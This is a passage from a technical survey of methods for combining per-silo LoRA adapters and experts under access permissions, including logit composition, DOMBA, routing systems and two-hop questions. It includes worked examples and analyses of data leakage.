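The distance is a poor guide to whether the manager gets the right answer. The query in the second row confuses silos and returns nobody, yet its distance is only 0.14. The query with the omission in the third row has a distance four times as large, although its answer at least includes the right person. An average of 0.3 could also mean either that every query is slightly wrong or that 70% are perfect and the rest are no better than a blank.

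A blank answer scores 1, so any method that averages above 1 does worse than one that writes nothing.

### Results

The table gives the mean distance over the three silos and four combinations, where lower is better. A normalised schema has the unique column names and simpler links described earlier.

| Method | Generated questions | Paraphrased | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoraHub without tuning | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.76 |
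| PEM addition | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| Maximum Difference | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Logit composition, schema not normalised | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Logit composition | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Joint baseline | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Model trained on combinations too | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Logit composition clearly beats the methods that combine adapters inside the network. LoraHub's queries are worse than blank ones on all three sets, and PEM addition's are worse than blank ones on the obfuscated set, where column names are arbitrary. PEM addition may have depended on guessing plausible names, which the obfuscated set was designed to reveal.

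Much of the success comes from normalising the schema. Without it, the distance on generated questions doubles to 0.42, which is worse than the joint baseline's 0.35. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the joint baseline used the normalised schema, but a company that can't rename its columns should expect the 0.42.

Logit composition compares less favourably with the joint baseline than Alabdulkareem and colleagues suggest. They write that it "again outperforms the generalization baseline" on paraphrased questions, but its mean distance is slightly worse, at 0.30 against 0.28 for the baseline. Composition is also slightly behind on obfuscated names. Both differences are small, and the paper rounds the distance for each silo and combination to one decimal place.

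Separating the single-silo questions from the cross-silo ones explains more than the overall means do. These averages come from the paper's rounded figures:

| Question set | Single silo, joint baseline | Single silo, logit composition | Cross-silo, joint baseline | Cross-silo, logit composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrased | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
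| Obfuscated | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In all three sets, composition is worse on single-silo questions and better on cross-silo questions, though only slightly better on the latter when names are obfuscated. The single-silo losses probably arise because the comparison includes two irrelevant models, and a token from either can be chosen when that model is confident but wrong.

The cross-silo advantage is more surprising, because the joint baseline has learned everything the separate adapters have. One possible explanation is that it also learned a misleading pattern from its training data, where a query that began with a column from one silo never continued with a column from another. A's adapter has learned only A's columns, so when A's model is confident enough for its prediction to be chosen as the next token, it can only move the query towards travel.

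The size of the advantage is uncertain because the combination of silos 1 and 2 accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between the overall means of composition and the joint baseline on generated questions. On that combination, the joint baseline scored 1.0, as bad as a blank answer, while composition scored 0.3.

### The missing accuracy figures

The joint baseline's exact accuracy on generated questions was 98% to 100% for single silos and 0% to 1.7% for combinations of silos. All the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/120, so each was probably measured on 120 questions, and 1.7% would be two correct answers. A method could therefore match or slightly beat this baseline on cross-silo questions and still get almost all of them wrong.

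Alabdulkareem and colleagues don't report exact accuracy for any composed model. They argue that raw accuracy depends on model size, and that the relevant measure is how much of the joint baseline's performance the composed model retains. But the same small model, Llama-2-7B, reached 98% to 100% on the generated combinations when it had trained on them, so it is large enough to write these queries. The joint baseline instead lacked examples that mix silos, and it is an open question how far a stronger model would make up for that.

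The other models' scores give a rough idea of what the missing figures might be. On paraphrased cross-silo questions, the model trained on combinations had distances of 0.1 to 0.2 and got 21% to 50% exactly right. The joint baseline had distances of 0.3 to 0.4 and got at most 3.3% right. Logit composition had distances of 0.2 to 0.4. If its errors are spread similarly, most of its cross-silo queries return the wrong records.

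The experiments also tested only one permission set, that of a user cleared for everything, so every composed model had all three adapters loaded. Nobody removed an adapter and then asked about its silo, so the claim of containment rests only on how the system is built, though that is a strong basis. The experiments don't show how well the method works for someone like the manager, who would have one fewer irrelevant model in the comparison.

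### The 2025 version and other models

Alabdulkareem and colleagues' 2025 workshop paper reports the test on generated questions again, with slightly different results. Logit composition improved from 0.21 to 0.19, while LoraHub went from 1.88 to 1.95 and Maximum Difference from 0.55 to 0.56. PEM addition and the joint baseline kept the same averages, but all four of the joint baseline's cross-silo scores shifted by one row in the table. Its score of 1.0 is now listed for the combination of all three silos instead of silos 1 and 2. The accuracies of the model trained on combinations shifted in the same way. At least one of the two tables therefore seems to have the wrong labels, and it isn't clear which combination was hardest.

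The workshop paper still uses Llama-2-7B and doesn't repeat the tests with paraphrased questions or obfuscated names. The paper acknowledges that, for real SQL translation, it is easier to put the permitted databases' schemas in the prompt. Ordinary code can select those schemas by the user's credentials, so this would be just as secure against leaks from other silos. The SQL task is a useful test of composition, but it isn't a good reason to deploy it. In a talk the same year, *Provably secure LLMs*, Barbu (2025) listed question answering over secure documents among the project's future goals.

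No one seems to have published a replication of logit composition on a newer model. Some later access-control systems don't need to combine adapters. For example, LOCKET, the system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, activates only one adapter for each request.

The nearest independent evidence comes from *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten adapters for Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and measured the loss on 256 ordinary language tasks. Averaging the adapters' predictions gave a lower loss than averaging their weights or training a single adapter on all the tasks (the equivalent of the joint baseline). This supports the general idea of keeping models separate until they make a prediction. However, each test question belonged to one task, so no model had to supply what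 another lacked, and the paper didn't test the maximum.

Lotfi and colleagues also found that averaging probabilities worked better than averaging logits, which they attribute to the inconsistent scale of logits. To avoid ten runs per token, they trained one adapter to imitate a weighted average of the ten predictions. This adapter needs only one run per token and did slightly better than the plain average. To use this method, a company with silos would have to train such an adapter for every permission set.

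### Requiring two models to agree

Taking the maximum makes a token likely if any one model gives it a high probability. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), short for "double model balancing", is instead designed to let every user benefit from all of the organisation's writing, including documents the user isn't allowed to read, without revealing the secrets in them. It makes a token likely only if two models both give it a high probability.

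The system divides the silos into two groups and trains one model on each. Suppose the first model is trained on the audit files, and the second on travel and contracts. Both learn how the company writes, but only the first is trained on files showing that the auditors suspect Norvik of fraud. A rule that favours the smaller of the two models' probabilities keeps the shared writing style and suppresses the suspicion about Norvik.

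Consider a receptionist who may read none of the three silos and asks what is wrong with Norvik. Only three tokens are plausible at the decisive point:

| | "fraud" | "delays" | "errors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on audit files | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Model trained on travel and contracts | 0.1% | 60% | 39.9% |

The harmonic mean of two numbers x and y is 2xy / (x + y). For "fraud", it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.001 / 0.801, or about 0.002, which is about twice the smaller number and far below the larger. For "delays" it is 0.2, and for "errors" about 0.133. Dividing each by their total of 0.335, so that the probabilities add up to 100%, gives 0.6% for "fraud", 60% for "delays" and 40% for "errors".

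The same calculation with other rules shows how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Final probability of "fraud" |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean (averaging probabilities) | 40% |
| Geometric mean (averaging logits) | 6% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.6% |
| Minimum | 0.5% |

Now suppose the chief auditor, who may read everything, asks the same question. The right answer is "fraud", and the auditor should get it even though the second model hasn't learned it. The maximum therefore works well here, while the minimum would leave the answer out. The minimum is better for the receptionist, because information that only one model has learned might be secret, and the maximum would reveal it nearly half the time.

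The maximum rule provides no protection of its own, so the system must exclude every forbidden adapter before combining the rest. The minimum rule allows forbidden knowledge into the session and protects it only if the other model lacks that knowledge.

Taking the minimum suppresses anything that only one model has learned, so even a clerk who is allowed to read the contracts can't get contract dates. Segal and colleagues solve this by training the other model on the permitted silo too. For the clerk, they would take a copy of the model trained on audit files and fine-tune it on the contracts. Both models can then predict that Norvik's contract ends in March, so the minimum no longer suppresses the date. It still suppresses the fraud allegation and the travel records, because only one model has learned each of them.

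*DOMBA* has no results on cross-silo questions because it didn't test the case where a user has permission for several silos. It only suggests that a mixture of experts could serve such users.

### What the guarantee covers

Before combining the models' predictions, the actual method divides each token's probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the same model gives to the whole vocabulary. The result, called the token's relative probability, measures how far the token stands out from a typical one. In the example, these divisors cancel if the two models give about the same tiny probabilities to all the other tokens.

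Segal and colleagues call a token exposed if its relative probability is higher in the combined model than in one of the two original models. Their theorem limits exposure for every token:

relative probability in the combined model / relative probability in either original ≤ λ√D

Here D measures how much the two models disagree on average. It is the geometric mean, over the vocabulary, of each token's larger relative probability divided by its smaller one. The constant λ is 1 for the minimum and 2 for the harmonic mean. If D is 4, the minimum can make a token stand out at most twice as much as it does in the less informed model, and the harmonic mean at most four times as much.

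They also prove that any way of combining the models must expose at least one token by √D or more, so the minimum is the best possible rule by this measure. The arithmetic mean does not limit exposure as the minimum does, because half of a large probability is still large, however small the other probability is.

The guarantee is weaker than containment. If someone rewrote the audit files, the first model would change, and the receptionist's answers could change slightly too. The audit files also influence the models loaded in every session, so a thief who copied those models would get that influence with them.

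It also depends on the two groups of silos sharing no secrets. If a note among the contracts mentions the suspected fraud, both models learn about it, and taking the minimum of their predictions does not block it. An administrator must put any silos that share secrets into the same group, and if a chain of shared secrets connects all of them, no safe division exists. Segal and colleagues expect that most organisations' documents are varied enough to divide, but they haven't tested this. In the running example, audits and contracts concern the same suppliers, so they may well have to go in the same group.

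### *DOMBA*'s results

The experiments used 22,742 reviews of 50 films and 10,829 recipes of ten kinds. Each film and each kind of recipe was a silo. The base model was OpenAI's original GPT from 2018, which has only 117 million parameters. The researchers chose it because its training data, a collection of books from 2015, contained little about the films and recipes.

The researchers measured usefulness by perplexity on unseen text from the user's own silo, where lower is better. One security test was a secret inference attack, in which the attacker sees a real sensitive phrase, such as an actor's name, and a harmless substitute, and uses the model's probabilities to guess which is real. In another test, the researchers planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each silo's training data and scored how likely the phrase was under the model. A score of s means that only a fraction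 1/2^s of phrases of the same length are more likely than the planted one, so a perfectly secure model would score about 1.

| System | Perplexity (recipes / films) | Secret inference AUC (recipes / films) | Planted phrase score (recipes / films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 14.5 / 28.0 |
| Two models, arithmetic mean | 17.8 / 43.6 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 14.8 / 23.9 |
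| Two models, harmonic mean | 20.1 / 48.4 | 0.64 / 0.66 | 3.5 / 2.4 |
| Full *DOMBA*, minimum | 16.9 / 42.5 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 2.9 / 2.4 |
| Separate model per silo | 27.9 / 54.2 | not needed | not needed |

Averaging the two models' probabilities gave almost no protection, as expected from the arithmetic. Using the minimum raised the share of alternatives likelier than the planted phrase in the film reviews from about one in 270 million to roughly one in five. The secret inference attack still did better than chance, especially on the film reviews. Across all the experiments, the highest exposure of any token was 4.69 with the minimum or harmonic mean and about 13 billion with the arithmetic mean.

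Separate models per silo were perfectly secure but predicted much worse, with a perplexity of 27.9 on recipes compared with 16.9 for *DOMBA*. This is an argument against strict separation, since a model trained only on pizza recipes doesn't learn what all recipes have in common. The gap would probably be smaller today, because a modern base model has already learned how people write recipes and contracts, and a silo adapter only has to add the private facts.

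*DOMBA* runs two models per token however many silos the company has, whereas logit composition runs one for each silo the user is allowed to read. For the manager, both methods run two models per token.

### When agreement fails to stop a secret

The minimum has a weakness that the theorem doesn't rule out. Suppose the model trained on audit files is even more certain than before and gives "fraud" 99.9%, "delays" 0.06% and "errors" 0.04%. If the other model is unchanged, the minimum is now 0.001 for "fraud", 0.0006 for "delays" and 0.0004 for "errors". Dividing by the total gives "fraud" a 50% chance, which makes it the most likely token.

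The second model still gives "fraud" a very low probability, but the first now gives almost no probability to anything else. The theorem still holds because it compares "fraud" with a typical token in the vocabulary, such as "umbrella", rather than with the other most likely tokens. If the rest of the vocabulary has a larger share of the probability, much of that 50% goes to irrelevant words instead, which protects the secret by producing nonsense. This result is calculated from the rule rather than observed in an experiment, and the planted phrases in Segal and colleagues' tests didn't leak this way. But those models were trained for at most four passes over the data, and an adapter trained to near-perfect recall is more likely to produce such extreme probabilities.

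Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) report a related failure in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*. They also split their texts between two models, then combined the predictions to avoid reproducing either model's texts word for word. They deliberately trained 7-billion-parameter models for 50 passes, until the models had memorised the texts, and measured the longest exact copies, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs. On abstracts of mathematics papers from one half, the model trained on that half copied 1,398 characters. Taking the geometric mean of the two models' predictions at each token reduced this to 342 characters, which is still several sentences.

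The rule chose each token without regard to what came before. Once the text has begun to follow a memorised passage, one model gives each next word a probability near 1, and the other gives no alternative a high probability. Abad and colleagues therefore developed CP-Fuse, which compares the probabilities that the models assign to the text so far and gives less weight to the model that has dominated. Copies fell to 56 characters, and the code that the combined models wrote passed about as many tests as before. On short stories, the geometric mean did nearly as well as CP-Fuse, at 37 characters compared with 28, so the risk of copying varies with the kind of text.

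These experiments show that a rule applied to each token separately can still let long memorised passages through. They used the geometric mean, which is more permissive than *DOMBA*'s minimum, so the minimum may not fail in the same way.

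## Choosing silos by the question

Merging and logit composition both work less well as the number of active silos grows, but an employee who is allowed to read fifty silos rarely asks about more than two or three at once. Routing uses the question to choose which of the permitted silo models to use and how much weight to give each.

Routing has to come after the permission filter, as it does in AdapterSwap. If the manager asks about false invoicing, the closest match is silo C, so a system that routed first would load an adapter the manager isn't allowed to use.

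LOCKET, the system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, also chooses an adapter for each request, but by the user's key instead of the subject of the question. Its gate depends only on the token in the first position, so rewording the rest of the prompt can't change the choice. In the paper's tests, it picked the correct adapter every time. If someone steals a key, the company replaces it and refits the gate without retraining any adapter. However, LOCKET's adapters represent disclosure policies, such as revealing or masking personal data, and exactly one is active per request. To serve the manager with LOCKET, the company would have to train a single adapter on travel and contracts together.

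### From similarity scores to weights

Lazier, Dhar and colleagues (2025), in *AC-LoRA*, route by comparing the question with the documents each adapter learned from. The comparison uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

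cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The system works in six steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the company trains one adapter per silo and stores an embedding of each document, labelled with its silo.
2. When the manager asks something, the system computes the question's embedding.
3. It discards all stored embeddings from silos outside the permission set.
4. It finds the remaining documents most similar to the question and loads the adapters for their silos.
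5. It turns the similarity scores into one weight per loaded adapter.
6. It multiplies each adapter's output by its weight and adds the results.

According to Papernotes' *AC-LoRA*, a summary of the paper, the system averages the scores of the documents it found in each silo, drops any silo whose average is below a threshold, and uses softmax to turn the remaining averages into probabilities. The addition happens inside the network's layers.

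Suppose the manager asks which employees visited a supplier whose contract ends in March, and the search returns two travel records with scores of 0.62 and 0.58 and one contract with 0.50. The averages are 0.60 for silo A and 0.50 for silo B. Since e^0.60 is 1.82 and e^0.50 is 1.65, A gets 1.82 / 3.47, or 52%, and B gets 48%. The correction to a layer is then

0.52 · B₁A₁x + 0.48 · B₂A₂x

where B₁A₁ is the travel adapter and B₂A₂ the contracts adapter. In the small example used for merging, the travel adapter alone would add (3, 0) to an input about both subjects, and the contracts adapter (0, 2). Together they now add about (1.57, 0.95), so each works at roughly half strength.

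If the mixing weights stay fixed for the whole question, this is an unequal average of the adapters' parameters, and it dilutes each adapter in the same way as an equal average. Routing therefore reduces the number of adapters that can interfere, but does not reduce interference between the ones it selects.

The formula also does little to separate relevant silos from irrelevant ones. Similarities between ordinary texts mostly lie between 0 and 1, so one silo's weight is usually at most e, or about 2.7, times another's. If a question only about travel scores 0.8 for travel and 0.2 for contracts, the contracts adapter still gets 35% of the weight. Most of the selection therefore has to come from the threshold. Multiplying the scores by 10 before applying the formula would cut that 35% to 0.2%, but it would also shift the weights for the manager's question to 73% and 27%, although that question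 needs both silos.

Lazier and colleagues report that the system performs as well as or better than other ways of mixing adapters on two datasets. The project's code page, Huawei's *AC-LoRA*, lists RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, and FlanV2, a large collection of ordinary language tasks. The system can also notify users that a better match lies outside their permissions, but this feature has its own security risks.

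### How well a short question identifies a silo

A question contains much less text than a document, so it may not be enough to identify the relevant adapter. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) measured this while using adapters to compress chatbot conversations. It grouped the conversations by topic, trained an adapter for each group, and selected an adapter by finding the most similar stored text. The selection was right about 72% of the time when based on both the prompt and the response, but only 55% when based on the prompt alone, which is all a system has before it writes the answer.

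In that study, a wrong adapter still gave, on average, more than half the benefit of the right one. The right adapter compressed text to 9% of its size, the average wrong one to 13%, and the base model to 18%. But a wrong adapter is useless to the manager, because the travel adapter contains no contract dates.

In *SEQR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) send each internal vector x to the adapter with the largest response, measured by the length of B_iA_ix. They expect an adapter to respond most strongly to text like its training data. The method needs no stored documents or trained router.

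Some adapters generally respond more strongly than others, which can distort the comparison. Take the input (0.6, 0.8) in the small example, which is somewhat more about contracts than travel. The travel adapter's response has length 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the contracts adapter's has length 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so travel ranks first. To correct for this, Fleshman and Van Durme subtract each adapter's average response on its own training data and divide by the standard deviation. If the averages are 3 for travel and 2 for contracts, and both standard deviations are 0.5, travel scores −2.4 and contracts −0.8, so contracts ranks first. In one of their set-ups, without the correction, the same adapter had the largest average response on every dataset.

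Computing every response in full would be slow with a large library of adapters. In SEQR, all the adapters share one random matrix A that training never changes, so SEQR computes z = Ax only once. It also splits each B_i in advance into Q_iR_i, where R_i is a small square matrix and Q_i preserves lengths, so R_iz has the same length as the full response. For 1,000 adapters of rank 8 in a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this takes 64,000 operations instead of 66 million. Sharing A had almost no effect on average accuracy over ten tasks.

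The size of the response may not be the right thing to measure. *LoRAWeaver* (November 2026) stores the typical direction of each adapter's output and selects the adapters whose response to the question is closest to their stored direction. In its comparison of scoring methods, the good results came from direction, not size. When choosing among adapters for different tasks, the method performed better than others that need no training and came close to a trained retrieval model.

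### What a router trained on pooled data reveals

Most routers in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks, learn from all the training data. For restricted silos this creates a leak even if the system never loads a forbidden adapter. Suppose the company trains a router on questions from A, B and C, and it gives these weights:

| Question about | A (travel) | B (contracts) | C (audit) |
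|---|---|---|---|
| Delmar | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Norvik | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The manager's session leaves out C's adapter. If the system doesn't rescale the remaining weights, it applies A and B a third as strongly to questions about Norvik as to questions about Delmar. A manager who notices that answers about Norvik are oddly vague could infer that another silo holds a lot of information about Norvik. Rescaling the weights to add up to 100% removes this clue, since A and B then get 50% each for both suppliers. But the audit files also influenced the router's scores for A and B during training, so those files could still affect the balance between A and B. Anyone who obtained a copy of the router could also read C's score directly.

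In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) therefore extend the containment requirement to the choice of models and the weights. They call this requirement non-interference and apply it even to where the output ends. They rule out learning the router from all the data and offer three replacements, which they call gates.

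The simplest gate applies when users name the silo their text belongs to, such as the project they are working on. The company measures in advance how well each silo's model predicts held-out text from every silo. The system then excludes the forbidden models and picks the few that best predicted the named silo's text, three by default. If a user names a forbidden silo, the system stops with an error.

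When the silo is unknown, the pairwise gate compares an embedding of the start of the user's text with one average embedding per permitted silo. It then adds a bonus for size, because models trained on more data sometimes predict better even off their subject:

adjusted score = cosine similarity + λ × (silo's share of the user's permitted training data)

The default λ is 0.4. If travel has a similarity of 0.60 and 20% of the data, its adjusted score is 0.68. Contracts, with a similarity of 0.50 and 80% of the data, gets 0.82 and ranks above travel. The shares have to exclude silos the user can't read, or the manager's results would depend on how many audit files exist.

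The cluster gate saves time by grouping similar silos beforehand and searching only the group closest to the text. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each group's centre from the permitted silos alone, to keep the others from affecting the choice. But the grouping uses the embeddings of all silos. If new audit files moved travel and contracts into different groups, the manager's search might stop finding one of them. That would violate Tiwari and colleagues' own definition, though the effect would be small and hard to exploit. Grouping silos by public descriptions, such as department names, would avoid this problem.

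*FlexOlmo* does train its router, but each data owner trains a separate row. The method starts from a public model, whose feed-forward networks (a main component of each layer) serve as the public expert. Each owner copies these networks, keeps the originals frozen, and trains only the copy and a row of numbers r_i for the router. The row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents. For an input x, expert i gets the score r_i · x. An engineer assembles the full model by stacking the owners' rows, and removes an owner's data by deleting that owner's expert and row.

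During this training, each private expert competes only with the public one, so A's score of 6 and B's score of 5 may not be comparable. *FlexOlmo* handles this by adding a negative number to each private expert's score, so that the expert has to score clearly higher than the public one. In a version with the public expert and three others, this raised the model's average score from 45.8 to 46.7. Training the experts alongside the frozen public one had a much larger effect, since the average was only 38.8 without it.

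An optional last step weakens the separation. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and the engineers then tune all the router's rows together on these documents. The choice of public documents depends on the private data, so a trace of silo C can end up in the rows for A and B and remain there after C's expert is removed. The trace would be faint, but containment requires that there be no trace at all. Leaving out the step lowered the average by only 1.1 points in both the small and full versions.

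### Weights that follow the text

Once the experts are chosen, Tiwari and colleagues combine them in one of two ways. They can merge the experts' parameters, using the gate's scores as weights, and run a single model. Or they can run each expert separately and average the predicted probabilities, with weights that depend on how well each expert has predicted the text so far:

weight of expert j = P(text so far | expert j) / sum of the same quantity over all chosen experts

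This formula is a poor fit for a cross-silo question because it assumes the text comes from one silo and estimates which one. Suppose the system has written ten tokens about contracts, and B's model gave each one a probability 1.25 times as high as A's did. B's combined advantage is 1.25^10, or 9.3, which gives it 90% of the weight. After twenty such tokens, it has 99%.

In the earlier query that begins `contract_end = 'September' AND`, A's model gives the correct next token, `visit_month`, a probability of 98%, while B's model gives it 19%. With equal weights, the average is 58%, and `visit_month` is the most likely token. With 90% of the weight on B, `visit_month` gets only 26%, and a second AND is most likely at 46%. The weights still favour B, which was useful for the previous condition, when they should shift to A.

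The experiments didn't test changing silos like this. Tiwari and colleagues treated 50 Reddit communities as silos for GPT-2 and 79 code repositories as silos for OPT, another older model. They measured perplexity on text from one silo at a time, under hundreds of randomly chosen permission sets. The table shows how far perplexity fell compared with the model trained only on public data.

| System | Reddit | Code |
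|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, all silos permitted, outputs averaged | 38% | 44–62% |
| Separate experts, all silos permitted, parameters merged | 29% | not tested |
| One model trained on everything (insecure) | 48% | about 75% |

When only one Reddit community was permitted, the average reduction was 11.5%, mostly because the one available expert was usually unrelated to the text. The gate that used the silo's name performed best, but the other two did nearly as well.

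Much of the improvement may have little to do with private facts. When the researchers blocked the expert for the community the text came from, the largest reduction on Reddit was only 8% lower, and the reduction on Python code was 4% lower. Other communities' experts evidently supplied most of the improvement, which suggests the experts mainly helped with how people write on Reddit or lay out a program.

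The two gates that work without a label also used far more text than a chatbot would have. By default, they chose the experts using a sample of 10,000 tokens, while the manager's question is only about fifteen tokens long. They chose again only after 500,000 tokens.

Running time increased by at most 1.9%. With GPT-2 Large and 10,000 silos, generating 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds, compared with 10.4 for one ordinary model. But the three experts ran on three graphics processors at once, so the method needed three times the hardware. The timings are also averages over 1,000 generated tokens. Choosing among 10,000 silos took 0.16 seconds, about as long as producing one token, so a user would wait roughly twice as long for the first word.

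### Results with separately trained experts

*FlexOlmo* is the largest test of routing among models trained on separate data. Its public model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Seven other experts were each trained on 50 billion tokens of one kind of text, such as news, mathematics or Reddit posts, as a stand-in for a private collection. The combined model has 37 billion parameters, so each private expert adds more than 4 billion, about a thousand times the size of each LoRA adapter in the *SecureLLM* experiments. Four of the eight experts are active at a time, and the selection can differ for every token and layer.

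The paper reports an average relative gain of 41% over the public model on 31 tasks, but in its results table for the full model, the average score rises only from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of 24%. The small version's average rises from 36.9 to 47.8, a relative gain of 30%. Averaging the experts' output probabilities, the best of the older methods, scores 47.6 in the full test.

About half of the total gain comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model could do almost nothing. The table compares some of the results with those of the best private expert on its own.

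| Test | Public model | Best private expert | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Nine multiple-choice sets | 68.7 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| College admission tests | 39.9 | 42.0 | 45.1 |

In the first three rows, the router had to find one obviously suitable expert, and the combined model did almost as well as that expert. The other three rows are more interesting because the combined model beat every model in it, even though the experts had never shared any data. But a benchmark such as MMLU covers many subjects, so part of the gain could come from sending history questions to one expert and physics questions to another, which would raise the average even if no single question needed both.

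Choosing one expert for the whole question worked much less well. In the small version, a language model read each question and named the most suitable expert. With Llama as the classifier, the mathematics score was 21.5, although the mathematics expert alone scored 50.4, so many questions must have gone to the wrong expert. With another classifier, the score was 41.5. *FlexOlmo* scored 51.5 even without the optional tuning.

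Removing the news expert lowered the score for writing news and hardly changed the other results. The researchers also tested whether someone with the weights could extract the training text. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and sampled ten continuations per document. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The attack extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model (which was not trained on them), 1.6% from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from the full *FlexOlmo*. The same attack extracted 60% from a model deliberately overfitted to a small dataset.

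An extraction rate of 0.7% is still 70 documents out of 10,000, which matters to an owner who hands an expert to another organisation. For private or sensitive data, *FlexOlmo* recommends training the expert with differential privacy before sharing it.

### When a question needs two silos

A router can easily choose only one silo for the manager's question. Suppose AC-LoRA retrieves the three most similar documents, and the best matches are travel records with similarity scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, followed by Norvik's contract at 0.50. All three retrieved documents come from silo A, so B's adapter is never loaded. The system might then give the incomplete answer, "Ruiz, Hale and Okafor". This failure is especially likely when one silo is much larger than the other. A company may have hundreds of trips on file for every contract, so near-identical travel records can fill all three places.

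Taking the best document from each permitted silo would bring the contract back, along with the best document from every irrelevant silo. A threshold could remove the irrelevant documents, but a threshold of 0.55 would remove the contract too. Part of the difficulty is that a single embedding represents the whole question, and a question half about travel and half about contracts may not be very close to either topic. The system could split the question and search for each part separately. The cluster gate also searches only one group of silos, so it can't select both A and B if they are in different groups.

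Routing each token separately avoids committing to one silo at the start. SEQR and *FlexOlmo* can both use B's model for the words about contracts and A's for the words about visits, within the same answer. Neither has a test that shows whether this works for questions like the manager's:

| System | Models active | Test material | Did a question need several silos? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdapterSwap | Best-ranked adapter | Second halves of web pages, each from one site | No |
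| LOCKET | One adapter, chosen by key | Emails, court cases and reviews | No, and its adapters aren't silos |
| AC-LoRA | Several adapters per question | Questions about single documents, and separate language tasks | No |
| SEQR | One adapter per vector | Ten separate language tasks | No |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Usually three experts | Text from one community or repository at a time | No |
| *FlexOlmo* | Four experts per token and layer | 31 standard benchmarks | Not by design |

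In Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit experiments, a single expert could give high accuracy when users had access to many communities, including the one the text came from. When users couldn't access that community, two to four experts worked best because they had to fill in for the missing one. A router can therefore score well on this kind of test by finding the one right silo, but choosing only one silo for the manager's question would give only half the answer.

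## Questions that chain facts from two silos

Once a router has picked the right two silos, the system still has to connect their facts. In the text-to-SQL tests, the database did this. The manager's question about who visited a supplier whose contract ends in March becomes a query that selects the traveller's name where `contract_end = 'March'`. The silo models supply the column names, and the database joins the two tables by matching rows that name the same supplier. Alabdulkareem and colleagues kept this step simple by using natural joins, which link tables automatically wherever they share a column name. No model has to store the fact that Ruiz visited Norvik or the date Norvik's contract ends.

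Silos of documents have no database to join their facts. Suppose the manager asks, "When does the contract of the supplier that Ruiz visited end?" The system has to find the supplier, Norvik, in silo A and then use that name to look up the end date, 31 March, in silo B. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Norvik the bridge entity. The question is hard because Norvik's name does not appear in it.

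### Why neither silo's model can be confident

A's model has learned that Ruiz visited Norvik in January, but it has not learned any contract dates. January is the only month it associates with Ruiz, so it may give "January" a high logit. B's model has learned both contract dates, but its training data never mentions Ruiz, so it can at best split its probability between March and September. A rule that follows the most confident model would then wrongly answer "January".

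Better calibration could stop A's model from outputting January, but it couldn't produce the right answer. The table shows what the answer should be for four versions of the company's records.

| | Norvik's contract ends in March, Delmar's in September | Norvik's contract ends in September, Delmar's in March |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz visited Norvik | March | September |
| Ruiz visited Delmar | September | March |

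A's logits can depend only on the row, because A's adapter was not trained on any contracts, and B's can depend only on the column. Suppose the highest logit that either model gives to either month, across all four versions, is A's logit for March in the top row. If the system keeps the maximum, March wins or ties in both cells of that row, but the right-hand cell should be September. The same problem occurs wherever the highest logit is, because every row and every column has one cell that should be March and one that should be September.

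Adding the logits fails too. Let a₁ and a₂ be March's logit minus September's in A's model for the two rows, and let b₁ and b₂ be the same difference in B's model for the two columns. The cells where March is correct require a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂ to be positive, so the sum of all four numbers must be positive. The other two cells require a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁ to be negative, so the same sum must also be negative, which is impossible. Averaging the logits or the probabilities fails for the same reason.

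This argument assumes that the system has to give the month straight away. If it can write the bridge first, A's model could supply "Norvik" after "Ruiz visited", and once the text reads "Ruiz visited Norvik, whose contract ends in", B's model can supply "March" from its own records. Writing down the bridge splits the question into two parts, each of which one of the models can answer. The argument also doesn't cover merged adapters, whose signals mix inside the network before it produces any logits.

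### A proof for merged adapters in one layer

Chen and colleagues want researchers to pause work on new ways of recycling adapters. They analysed merged adapters in a very simple transformer with one layer and a single attention head that gives the earlier tokens equal weight. Its parameters are random and fixed, except for the output matrix W, which turns the network's internal representation of a prompt into a score for each possible answer.

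In this model an adapter changes W to teach it one fact. Let φ₁ be the internal pattern for the prompt "Ruiz visited". The smallest rank-one change that makes the model answer "Norvik" is

ΔW₁ = (Norvik − old answer) φ₁ᵀ / |φ₁|²

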